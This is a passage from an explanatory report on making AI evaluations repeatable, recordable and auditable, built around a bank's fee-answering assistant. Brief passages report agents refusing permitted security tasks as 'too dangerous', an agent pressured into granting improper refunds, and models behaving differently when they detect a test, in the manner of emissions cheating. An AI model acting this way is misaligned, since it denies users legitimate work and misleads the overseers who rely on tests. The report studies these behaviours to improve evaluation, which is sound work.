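A full analysis would also check whether an endpoint affects some versions more than others, which does not happen in these figures. The measurement variance is 2 + 6.7 = 8.7 out of a total of 39.3, or 22%. Engineers usually compare standard deviations, which gives a ratio of 47%. Under the car industry's manual on measurement systems, a ratio below 10% is good and one above 30% is generally unacceptable, so this test would fail.

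That ratio depends on which versions the team includes. Adding a terrible fourth version would increase the total variance and make the ratio look better, although the test would be no more precise. For a pass-or-fail decision, a more useful measure is how often the same assistant would get a different verdict. With 1,000 questions, the exact method allows at most four wrong answers, so version 1 passes both runs at endpoint A, one of two at B and neither at C. A test is unfit for a pass-or-fail decision if the verdict on an unchanged assistant depends this much on conditions the bank had regarded as interchangeable. The same test could still show that version 1 is better than version 3, because version 1's worst run has fewer errors than version 3's best.

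More runs would reduce only the repeatability variance of 2. Differences between endpoints add more variance, and they may be real. If customers will use endpoint C, version 1 does give them more wrong answers. The bank should therefore test the endpoint that customers will use and treat a move to another endpoint as a change of system.

### A judge that failed its own test

Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model could predict, from a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem, if the final answer would be right. They first set thresholds for how steady the model's judgments had to be, and committed to stopping if it missed them. It missed them in both attempts, so they never tested their original question.

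In the first attempt, the judge gave each of four solutions a probability of being correct. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the measurement, the probabilities moved by a median of only 0.007, well within the permitted 0.03, but the order of the solutions was much less stable. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the median agreement was 0.40, below the threshold of 0.90. In about 84% of problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so the judge gave them nearly equal probabilities and tiny shifts changed their order. More sampling would not have helped much. In a simulation of a design with 748,000 calls to the model, the ranking failed the threshold all 500 times.

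In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten solutions at temperature zero. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 identical requests at least 24 hours after the first run. They had required exactly the same ranking for 99 of them but got it for 78, although the information the provider returned with each reply had not changed. The top-ranked solution matched in 95 cases and 98.6% of pairs stayed in the same order, so someone who chose one of these looser measures afterwards could have called the judge stable.

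Follow-up tests ruled out the overnight wait as the cause. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Zhu and Zhang then tested four providers, each with a different model, and found median same-day agreement of 74% to 88%. Two of the four returned a "fingerprint" that is supposed to identify the system behind a reply. OpenAI's fingerprint changed many times in a day, but replies with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than others. About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same.

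These figures overstate the problem for the bank. One swap among ten nearly equal solutions counts as a disagreement, whereas the bank's assistant can reword an answer completely and still give the right fee. The bank does, however, also risk setting a threshold without knowing whether it can be met. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither of their thresholds was achievable.

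### Agents that work in several steps

*Agents* are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by searching a database and then issuing a refund. Repeated runs have more chances to diverge, because a different first step leads to different later ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

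Rabanser and colleagues measure *outcome consistency* by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. Four successes in five runs score 0.36 and three in five score 0.04, so even occasional changes of outcome lower the score sharply. They found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

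Agents handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. This matters for the bank, whose customers will not use the wording in its test set. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and stronger models have come out since. The customer service cases are close to the bank's use, but there are only 26 of them.

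Getting a question right every time is a stricter standard than the bank's own. An assistant that gave wrong answers at random 1% of the time would meet the bank's limit exactly, but if each question were asked five times, it would get about 5% of the questions wrong at least once. If the bank wants every customer who asks a given question to get the same correct fee, it needs a separate criterion.

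### When several institutes run the same test

Government institutes have run the same tests to see whether their results agree. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first of these exercises, held in October and November 2024. Institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks.

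On a set of school mathematics problems, the US institute measured 96.4% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The three teams then shared their code and logs and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long an answer it allowed. After the teams fixed both, the software stopped marking some solved problems as wrong, and Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

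On a reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3, with a stated margin of error of 0.4 points. The US institute gave it detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7, with a margin of 0.3. Neither margin accounted for the choice of prompt, which changed the score by more than nine points. A bank that publishes a failure rate with a narrow confidence interval has the same problem if another reasonable template would have moved the rate outside that interval.

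The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, Australia and the European Union gave two open models ten attempts at each of 79 computer-security tasks. One model had mixed results on 49% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model did so on 57%. A single attempt at each task would not have shown this variation.

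Temperature had a limited effect on average scores. South Korea's institute tested a model on fraud and data-leak tasks at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in how often it behaved safely. In the security tests, one model did worse at high temperatures while the other barely changed. Seah and colleagues also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but some failures may have been due more to the test than to the model.

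### What makes results steadier

The simplest control is for the bank to keep constant whatever it can. It should use a dated model name, and log the name that comes back with each reply in case the provider has switched versions. It should also keep the same provider, template and scoring software. Running the model on its own computers would give the bank more control, but it would still need to test under realistic traffic, as the server-load experiment showed.

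Repeated trials reduce the variation that remains. In the security tests, the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts but changed little between five and ten. In simulations by Zhu and Zhang, two rankings that each combined the results of five calls matched exactly 98% of the time, rising to 99.9% with nine calls each. However, if the bank marks only the most common of five answers, it is testing a system that its customers do not use, since each of them gets a single answer. Averaging the failure rate over the five answers avoids this problem.

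The bank could keep a fixed set of questions, called *reference items*, separate from the official test and run them before each test to see whether the results match earlier ones, much as a laboratory checks its scales with a known weight. The set should include questions that the assistant gets right only some of the time, because those are likely to reveal a small change first. For a model that others have tested, the network recommends a similar check against published scores. Passing such a check is only weak reassurance. In a later five-day study by Zhu and Zhang, the judge passed its preliminary check on the day when its rankings were least stable.

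Shared testing software, such as the UK's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, removes many accidental differences between teams if they also use the same version and settings. Sharing software can also hide mistakes, because two teams with the same bug will get the same wrong result. The three institutes in the 2024 exercise found the answer-extraction problem because they had not done everything the same way. For an important decision, it is probably worth having a second team write its own scoring code and compare the marks on a few hundred answers.

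### Does the output have to be identical?

The assistant arguably does not need to produce the same words twice, because the bank's limit is on the share of wrong answers. If that share stays the same from run to run, individual answers can vary, just as a pollster can get a reliable estimate without reaching the same people twice.

For the bank's 1% criterion, I think this reply is right, but it changes what the bank has to demonstrate.

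Suppose the assistant gets 8 of 1,941 answers wrong in one run and 16 in the next, with fresh questions each time. The increase could be chance rather than a serious decline, because if nothing had changed, 24 errors would still split at least that unevenly between two equal runs about 15% of the time. The bank should decide in advance how large a difference would count as a change, and collect enough answers to detect a difference of that size.

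The plan allows 12 errors, so the two runs would also lead to different decisions. When the failure rate is close to the limit, the verdict can change between runs even if the rate stays the same. The bank can make the verdict steadier with a larger sample or a better assistant, but not by rerunning the test until it passes.

Identical output still matters when someone investigates a particular mistake. If a customer complains that the assistant gave the wrong overdraft fee, and it gives the right one when an auditor repeats the question, the auditor has learned very little about what the customer saw and would need a saved copy of the original answer to find out.

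## What must a test record contain?

If a customer disputed one of the assistant's answers, the bank would find the saved copy in the assistant's live logs, which it keeps for such complaints. The test record is for someone who has to judge the test itself, perhaps a year later, when the people who ran it have left the bank. To decide what to include, the bank can list the questions an auditor is likely to ask and check that the record contains the answers.

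Two recent documents cover much of what a test record must contain. The first is NIST's AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of practices for planning, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. Comments closed in March, and by late November NIST had not announced a final version. NIST's newest draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), instead covers tests that measure how much AI improves what people can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed the second document, its first on best practice, in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

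Both documents are mainly about measuring what a model can do, and the Network leaves out how to build a test and interpret its results. The bank has built its own test and has to act on the result, so its record also needs to include the source of the criterion and the decision the bank then made.

### Before the run

An auditor will first ask what the assistant had to achieve and who set that requirement. The record therefore includes the 1% limit on wrong answers, the definitions of an answer and a wrong answer, the questions the limit applies to, and the minutes of the meeting where the risk committee set the limit. Without the minutes, the auditor could not rule out that a developer suggested 1% after seeing a result of 0.9%.

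The record must also contain the test plan, which sets out how many answers the team will collect, how it will pick the questions, who will mark the answers, which statistical method applies, and which results count as a pass, a breach or inconclusive. The plan must be dated before the run. If an auditor finds two wrong answers in 628 and no dated plan, they cannot tell from the saved answers whether the team always meant to collect 628 or meant to stop at 299 and extended the test after each failure. Extending the test in this way makes a bad assistant more likely to pass.

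Researchers call this *preregistration*. The Network describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before work with the model begins. Drafting the report that early exposes gaps in the plan. For example, a team drafting the text for an inconclusive result will soon notice if nobody has decided what happens next.

If a plan has to change, for example because the call-centre data turn out to be missing a month, the record should include both versions, the reason for the change, and whether anyone had already seen results.

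### The system and the questions

The auditor will also want to know whether the tested assistant is the one customers use. The model's name is not enough to establish this, because the bank has added a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before every conversation), a tool that looks up fees, and filters that block some replies, and a change to any of these can change the answers. The record needs the version of each, the fee schedule the tool used, and the provider and endpoint. The Network also asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on, and why. The bank has to test with the filters on because customers will have them, whereas a researcher studying what the underlying model could do might reasonably switch them off.

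Settings include the temperature, the maximum reply length, how much the model reasons before answering, the prompt template and the number of trials. If an auditor reran the bank's test without knowing its settings and got a different failure rate, nobody could tell what the difference meant.

The record includes the source of the questions, the dates they cover, any questions the team left out, and how the team drew the sample. If the team also saves the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random selection), an auditor can repeat the draw and get the same list. This makes it much harder to swap a difficult question for an easy one unnoticed.

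The record should also show which questions the developers had already seen. The Network recommends dividing test data into three non-overlapping sets: a handful of items for first experiments, a tuning set for adjusting prompts and settings, and an evaluation set that nobody looks at until tuning is over. It calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. At that split, the bank's 628 test answers would require a pool of roughly 2,100 to 3,100. The Network adds that the absolute size of a set usually matters more than its share, so the bank can decide the size of the final test first and tune on the rest.

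### During the run

An auditor who sees only a total has to trust that the answers were marked correctly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The bank's record should hold every question and reply word for word, with the time, the model name returned with the reply, the correct fee and the mark. An auditor could then mark fifty of the answers again.

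If a language model marks the answers, acting as the judge, the record needs its logs too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the judge's input, marking instructions and decision. Suppose the judge marks a correct overdraft fee as wrong. The logged input would show whether the judge misread the answer or was given an out-of-date fee schedule. An out-of-date schedule would affect many other marks.

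Auditors should also ask how many attempts the team made, because the record of a successful run doesn't show how many other versions failed first. The Network advises evaluators to list the settings they tried and discarded, with reasons, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run.

The record should also include incomplete runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests filtering them out when preparing logs for study. That is sensible for an analyst's working copy, but the original logs should stay on file because excluding incomplete runs can change the verdict. For example, if the assistant tends to time out on complicated questions, dropping every timeout makes the test easier.

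The last item from the run is the code that scored the answers and calculated the result, identified by its *commit hash*, which specifies one exact version of the software. An auditor can use this code to check that the reported figure follows from the saved answers. This check would uncover errors like the faulty answer extraction in the institutes' 2024 exercise.

### The result and the people behind it

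The record should report the number of failures, the method and the confidence bound, with enough digits to show which side of the limit the bound is on. For two failures in 628, the exact upper bound is 0.999%. If this is rounded to "1.0%", the reader can't tell whether the bound was above or below 1%.

The team should also write down, while it still remembers, what the test did not cover. An auditor can work out some gaps from the list of questions, such as having none in Welsh. Others are much harder to spot from outside, for example if the team ran the whole test on a Sunday, when few people were using the system.

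A test record should name people who can answer the auditor's questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or user of the system. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting the context of an audit, on the grounds that context affects every evaluation. The bank should list who ran, reviewed and approved the test, and state whether any of them helped build the assistant.

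Finally, the record includes what the bank decided and what it did about the wrong answers. The developers will probably want to fix those before launch. If they do, customers will get an untested version of the assistant, and the record will describe the earlier version.

### A record for the fee assistant

The entries below are invented. In practice each would link to the underlying files.

| Field | Entry |
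|---|---|
| Criterion and source | At most 1% of fee answers wrong. Risk committee minutes, 12 January 2026, with definitions. |
| Plan and decision rule | The committee approved the plan on 2 March 2026. Collect 628 answers. Zero to two wrong: pass. Three to eleven: inconclusive, and the assistant stays offline. Twelve or more: breach. |
| System | Dated model name, provider and customer endpoint; system prompt 14; fee lookup tool 3.2, using the fee schedule of 1 March 2026; filters on. |
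| Questions | Random draw from 41,300 customer conversations, December 2025 to February 2026, one fee question from each. Seed and list on file. Developers had seen none of them. |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, as in live use. Template 5. One trial per question. |
| Outputs | The team asked 698 questions on 9 March. The assistant answered 628 and passed 70 to an adviser. |
| Scores | 626 right, 2 wrong. One gave last year's foreign-cash fee and one omitted the monthly overdraft cap. |
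| Marking | Two people marked every answer separately and disagreed on nine. A third person found eight of the nine right and one wrong. No LLM judge. |
| Other runs | Three requests failed when the team's network dropped, and the team resent them as the plan allows. Two pilots of 20 tuning questions. No earlier official test of any version. |
| Analysis code | Commit 7f3a91c. |
| Result | 0.32% wrong. Exact 95% upper bound: 0.999%. |
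| Known limits | English only. Single questions, no long conversations. Six of the bank's 48 fees never came up. |
| People | The head of testing ran it and a compliance manager reviewed it. Neither helped to build the assistant. Both work for the bank. |
| Decision and follow-up | The committee approved launch on 16 March. Developers will correct both errors in the next version, which needs its own test. |

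An auditor with only an hour should start with the nine answers on which the markers disagreed. If the third person had found one more of them wrong, the result would have been inconclusive and the assistant would have stayed offline. The auditor might then ask about the foreign-cash fee. It accounts for only one wrong answer in 628, but if the assistant always quotes last year's fee, every customer who asks about it will get the wrong amount.

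### What the logs reveal

Reading the logs sometimes shows that a score is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent helps simulated customers change or cancel flights and must follow the airline's policy. They looked for tasks that nearly all agents failed, and for tasks where stronger agents did relatively worse. Language models then reviewed the logs, and people checked the findings.

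Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. These figures imply that agents completed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks every time, so most of the failures in the original score came from faulty tasks. The bank's test allows only two failures, so three wrong entries in its answer key would keep an assistant that made no mistakes from being deployed.

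The same logs also showed a weakness that the score had hidden. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the airline's policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar overall scores, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. With only 13 tasks, the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere, but a bank would still want to know about such a difference before it let an assistant waive fees. Princeton University researchers checked transcripts from the same benchmark against a list of rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model they studied.

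Logs can also reveal contamination. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one agent supplied with the benchmark had real test tasks among its worked examples. The evaluators discovered this only after they had finished testing it. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using similar checks to find and fix cheating in its own tests.

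Low scores can also be misleading. Dubois and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of 40 computer-security challenges and got surprisingly poor results. In some of the low-scoring transcripts, the agents had declined to carry out key steps, often calling them too dangerous, and the scoring did not distinguish these refusals from inability. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of the refusals, because the models phrased them in many ways.

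People can read all 628 of the bank's answers in a few days. Agents' logs may run to thousands of steps. Evaluators then need a language model to search them, which carries the same risk of error as any LLM judge. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample by hand first. The sample should include passes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have used a shortcut.

### Published formats

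Most published results come with much less documentation than the bank's record. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a result, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside organisations gave about 17%. The developers may have the settings in their own files, but an outside reader cannot tell.

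Incomplete labels also make it unclear what a score refers to. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark. A reader could easily take the figure for a score on all of MATH.

Several groups have proposed standard formats. STREAM sets out what developers should disclose about tests in the reports they publish with new models, and Eval Factsheets is a template for describing an evaluation. Reuel and colleagues found that each partly covers what a report should contain, but neither specifies how to store the data from individual runs. Inspect, the UK's testing software, has a format for run data but no reporting template. The AI Verify report, with its process checklist and technical results, suits a manager who wants an overview, but an auditor checking the 1% limit would still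 need the assistant's replies.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards combine run data with descriptions of benchmarks and models. The cards omit most decisions made before a run, because few evaluators publish those decisions, and refer readers to preregistration instead. The bank could therefore use a card as a public summary, but it would have to keep its dated plan and discarded runs elsewhere.

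*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that software can check. It builds on OSCAL, a NIST format for security controls that the US government requires when it authorises cloud services. Separate OSCAL files can hold the requirements, the test plan, the results and the repairs still to do. The paper adds 16 properties for AI, including the threshold, the reason for choosing it, the risk it addresses, and whether a failure should stop the process or only trigger a warning.

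In the credit-scoring example, the software ran five checks on a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The data failed the check for differences between age groups because its ratio was 0.286, below the required 0.50, and the software automatically opened a repair item. The main advantage is that the software produces the evidence while the developers train the model, so nobody has to reconstruct it months later for an auditor.

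None of the 16 properties is for sample size or uncertainty. The bank could work around this by making the confidence bound the measured value, so that the software compares 0.999% with 1%. If it used the observed rate instead, the software would record two failures in 500 as a pass. The bank would also need a way to record "inconclusive", because the software can only mark a requirement as satisfied or not satisfied.

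A test record can be in a valid format and still contain a wrong number. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report the ratio between men and women in the credit data as 0.818 in their table of results, which passes the 0.80 minimum, but as 0.787 in the breakdown by group, which fails. The two figures may come from different parts of the data, but an automatic check of the file's format would not have detected the discrepancy.

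### Who can see the record

The bank cannot publish all of this. ISED recommends openness by default, but would hold back dangerous material, working attack methods, and test questions that would lose their value once public. Developers may train later models on published questions, deliberately or not, and a high score then shows only that the model has seen the test. They can also generate similar questions from the published ones, so ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

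This problem is worst for fixed benchmarks. The bank draws new questions for every official test, so it could publish the old ones, after removing personal details, with little harm to the next test. It has to keep the reference items private because it reuses them.

Personal details are harder to handle. Customers mention their names, account numbers, divorces and debts when they ask about fees. The bank can mask names before the test without affecting the answers, but changing a balance or a date might change the correct fee. A customer with an unusual story may also be recognisable even without a name. Kirgis and colleagues recommend combining anonymisation with controlled access, which lets approved evaluators read logs that are withheld from the public.

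For other failures, publishing the full test record creates a security problem. If the bank finds a message that makes the assistant reveal account details, publishing that message would show criminals what to type. The bank could publish the number of successful attacks and a general description, and give the exact wording only to the people who fix the fault or check the repair.

ISED distinguishes between the public, the system's developers, and trusted bodies such as governments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly proposes a "disclosure ladder", with a review procedure for hazardous information. The table applies the same idea to the people likely to ask the bank for its record.

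| Reader | What the bank could provide | What it would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The criterion, test date, number of answers and failures, confidence bound, known limits and who ran the test, with some old questions as examples | Reference items, logs, the system prompt and details of attacks |
| A customer with a complaint | The public summary, a copy of that customer's own conversation and the correct fee | Other customers' conversations |
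| An auditor | The whole record, including discarded runs, on the bank's own computers and with personal details masked | Unmasked logs, except where the auditor needs them to check a mark |
| A regulator | The whole record, including repairs, with unmasked logs where the law allows | Only what the law protects |

The public has to take more on trust than the auditor does. A reader who sees "two wrong out of 628" cannot re-mark the answers, so the published summary should include whether anyone outside the bank has done so. As a customer of the model's developer, the bank is in a similar position to the public, and it can ask for redacted logs before it signs a contract.

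These decisions also affect how long the bank keeps the record. The Network advises evaluators to keep the settings with the full logs, which may be impossible to interpret without them. For the fee assistant, the old fee schedule is just as important. The bank should keep all of this while the tested version is in use, and afterwards for as long as a customer can still complain about an answer, or longer if the law requires it. Storing 628 short conversations costs almost nothing. Privacy is the only reason to delete anything, and the bank can address most of that concern by destroying the key that links the masked questions to real customers once nobody needs it to check the marks.

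## How can an outsider check that the record is true?

Everything in the bank's test record comes from the bank. An outsider who doubts it can read the report for contradictions, re-mark some of the answers, run the same test again, or run a new test on different questions. These checks are listed from weakest to strongest, and each can expose false records that the weaker ones would miss.

### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

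With only the report, a reader can recalculate the confidence bound, confirm that 698 questions minus 70 referrals leaves 628 answers, and see whether the committee approved the plan before the run. These checks expose careless mistakes and clumsy fraud, but they would not detect a consistent set of invented results.

The auditor needs the transcripts to re-mark answers, and must choose the sample because the bank might offer only good answers. Suppose the test team marked ten wrong answers as right. If the auditor re-marks 50 of the 628 answers, picked at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 57%. Re-marking 150 raises that chance to 94%.

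A single false mark could change the bank's result, because a third wrong answer would have made it inconclusive. Re-marking a sample of 50 answers would give the auditor only an 8% chance of finding that mark, and the auditor would have to re-mark 597 for a 95% chance. It therefore makes sense to re-mark all 628, which takes about 21 hours.

The team could also have made up replies in the transcripts or deleted a failed run. The model provider's bill is a useful cross-check because the bank does not write it. If the provider charged for 1,400 requests on 9 March and the record shows about 700, the bank has to explain the difference.

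By re-performing the test, the auditor would expose invented replies and could expose a lucky pass. The auditor needs the questions, settings and scoring code, and the version of the assistant that the bank tested. The results will not match exactly, but large differences are suspicious. If the auditor found ten wrong answers where the bank reported two, chance would be a poor explanation, because two honestly reported runs would split 12 errors at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

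An auditor cannot rerun the test if the provider withdraws the old model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that independent replication depends on continued access to the same version after updates. The bank should therefore have the auditor rerun the test soon after the original, preferably before launch.

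Rerunning the same test repeats its faults. If the developers had secretly tuned the assistant to the test questions, it would pass both times. The auditor could expose this with a new test, by drawing fresh customer questions, working out the correct fees from the fee schedule, and applying the same decision rule. The auditor would need recent customer questions and permission to query the assistant, but not the bank's own results. A pass would give the auditor separate evidence that the assistant meets the limit, though it would not prove that the bank's record was honest.

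The auditor should ask these questions through the same channel as customers, so that nobody can give the test special treatment. Volkswagen's cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) warns that the same deception is possible with machine learning. A model may also behave differently under test even if its developer is honest. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found that leading models behave differently depending on who they believe is asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI lab.

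### NIST's tests on withheld data

Someone has to keep new test items secret until the test, and a public body can do this for general-purpose models. NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme in July 2026. Data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for testing. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring, and publishes the scores with their uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The developers cannot train on the data because they never see it.

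AITE is voluntary and still very small. It started with results from one model on three tests, which involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics data and events in videos. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks and datasets. On its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, NIST warns that a model's results may not carry over to new data and tasks, and says that it does not endorse the products it tests.

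The bank could offer its fee questions as a dataset and learn how leading models handle them, but it would still have to test its own assistant. Withholding data also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in the answer key. Researchers found the faulty tasks in the airline benchmark described earlier only because they could read them.

### How much access does an auditor need?

With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so black-box tests can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access.

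Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two other kinds of access. *White-box* access covers the model's weights and internal calculations, and lets auditors retrain the model. *Outside-the-box* access covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

The main example is a model that may adjust its answers to please users according to their politics. A black-box auditor can only try examples and look for signs of this. A white-box auditor could also check whether the model's internal calculations contain any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers in this way.

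*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an outside auditor needs at least black-box access, which means being able to query the finished system. Training data and design documents cannot establish how a system behaves, because the same data and design can produce models that behave differently. The paper adds that querying reveals few trade secrets, and that the same procedure works even after the developer changes the model's design.

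Both papers can be right, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. For the bank's 1% limit, black-box access to the assistant is enough, provided the auditor can draw questions at random from those customers ask. The random draw supplies the further assumption needed for a statistical conclusion. Random questions would not support a claim that no message can make the assistant reveal account details, because an attacker does not choose messages at random. To find out how many versions failed before one passed, the auditor needs outside-the-box access to the bank's files, because querying the assistant cannot provide that information.

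Wider access creates problems for developers. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities behind a model's word choices can reveal details of its design, and that arranging access takes staff time. They think developers can manage most of these problems with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Casper and colleagues also suggest letting auditors run white-box analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model.

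How well an outsider can check the record also depends on how much time they have. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A short evaluation leaves little time to find and fix faults in the test itself. An audit report should state how long the auditor had as well as what the auditor could see.

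### Is the tested system the one in use?

The auditor can check that customers are using the tested system by comparing version numbers, but the bank and its provider supply those numbers. A statistical comparison of replies is more independent.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model. In their main experiments, they sent 25 prompts to both and collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each. They then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt and counted the positions where both had the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sources is:

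distance = average match within the trusted copy's replies + average match within the endpoint's replies − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sources serve the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. To see how large a distance could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

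In simulations, this test detected altered versions of a model, such as quantised ones, with a median power of 77%. It nearly always detected a swap to a different model, except between some closely related ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

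A difference does not prove dishonesty, since ordinary choices of chips and server software also change a model's replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this by comparing an endpoint with a range of legitimate set-ups. Its false alarm rate stayed within its target on all 26 honest endpoints tested, and it needed a few hundred requests to detect cases where a provider secretly used another model for 10% of requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses similar cheating by resellers and also tries to identify the substitute model and estimate how often the reseller uses it.

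The bank has no trusted copy, because its provider does not release the model's weights. It can use the assistant's earlier replies as the basis for comparison instead. During the official test in March, the team could save ten replies to each of 25 extra prompts, and in July the auditor could send the same prompts through the customer channel. A significant difference between the two sets of replies would mean something had changed, perhaps the model or the system prompt. It would not show that the assistant now gets more fees wrong, so the next step would be a new test. Finding no difference would be only moderately reassuring, given how often the method missed altered models in simulations.

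### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

Technical tools can make a record harder to alter unnoticed. A *hash* is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character gives a different string. The bank could send the auditor a hash of its test plan on 2 March without revealing the plan. If the plan the bank produces a year later has the same hash, nobody has rewritten it. A *digital signature* shows whose key was used to sign a file, and a timestamp from an outside service shows that the file existed by a certain date.

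These tools cost almost nothing and would expose a plan that someone wrote after seeing the results, but they cannot show that a file was true when it was made. The team could also hash ten plans and later produce only the one that suits the result. To prevent this, the auditor should agree in advance to accept only one plan for each test, with any changes logged as they happen.

*Trusted hardware* protects the test while it runs. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, where the computer's owner can't read or change it. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program, which an auditor could use to confirm that a particular model and scoring program produced the results. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite earlier studies of image models in which running a model this way took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as normal. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the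 chip could let someone fake the result.

### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that it performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data it used. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe how a financial institution could prove that a credit score came from its approved model while keeping the model secret:

1. The auditor sends a request. The institution's engineers write down the purpose of the audit, the model it covers and the type of proof they will use.
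2. The engineers convert the model into a long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for operations that do not fit this form. They hash the result, including the model's weights, so that nobody can swap the model later without changing the hash.
3. They combine the hashes of all the inputs the regulator has approved into a single hash, called a *Merkle root*. This lets them prove that an input is on the approved list without revealing the list.
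4. They give the auditor a key for checking proofs.
5. They run the model on an approved input and generate a proof that the hashed model produced this score from an input on the list.
6. The auditor checks the proof using the key and the two hashes, and records the result as compliant or non-compliant.

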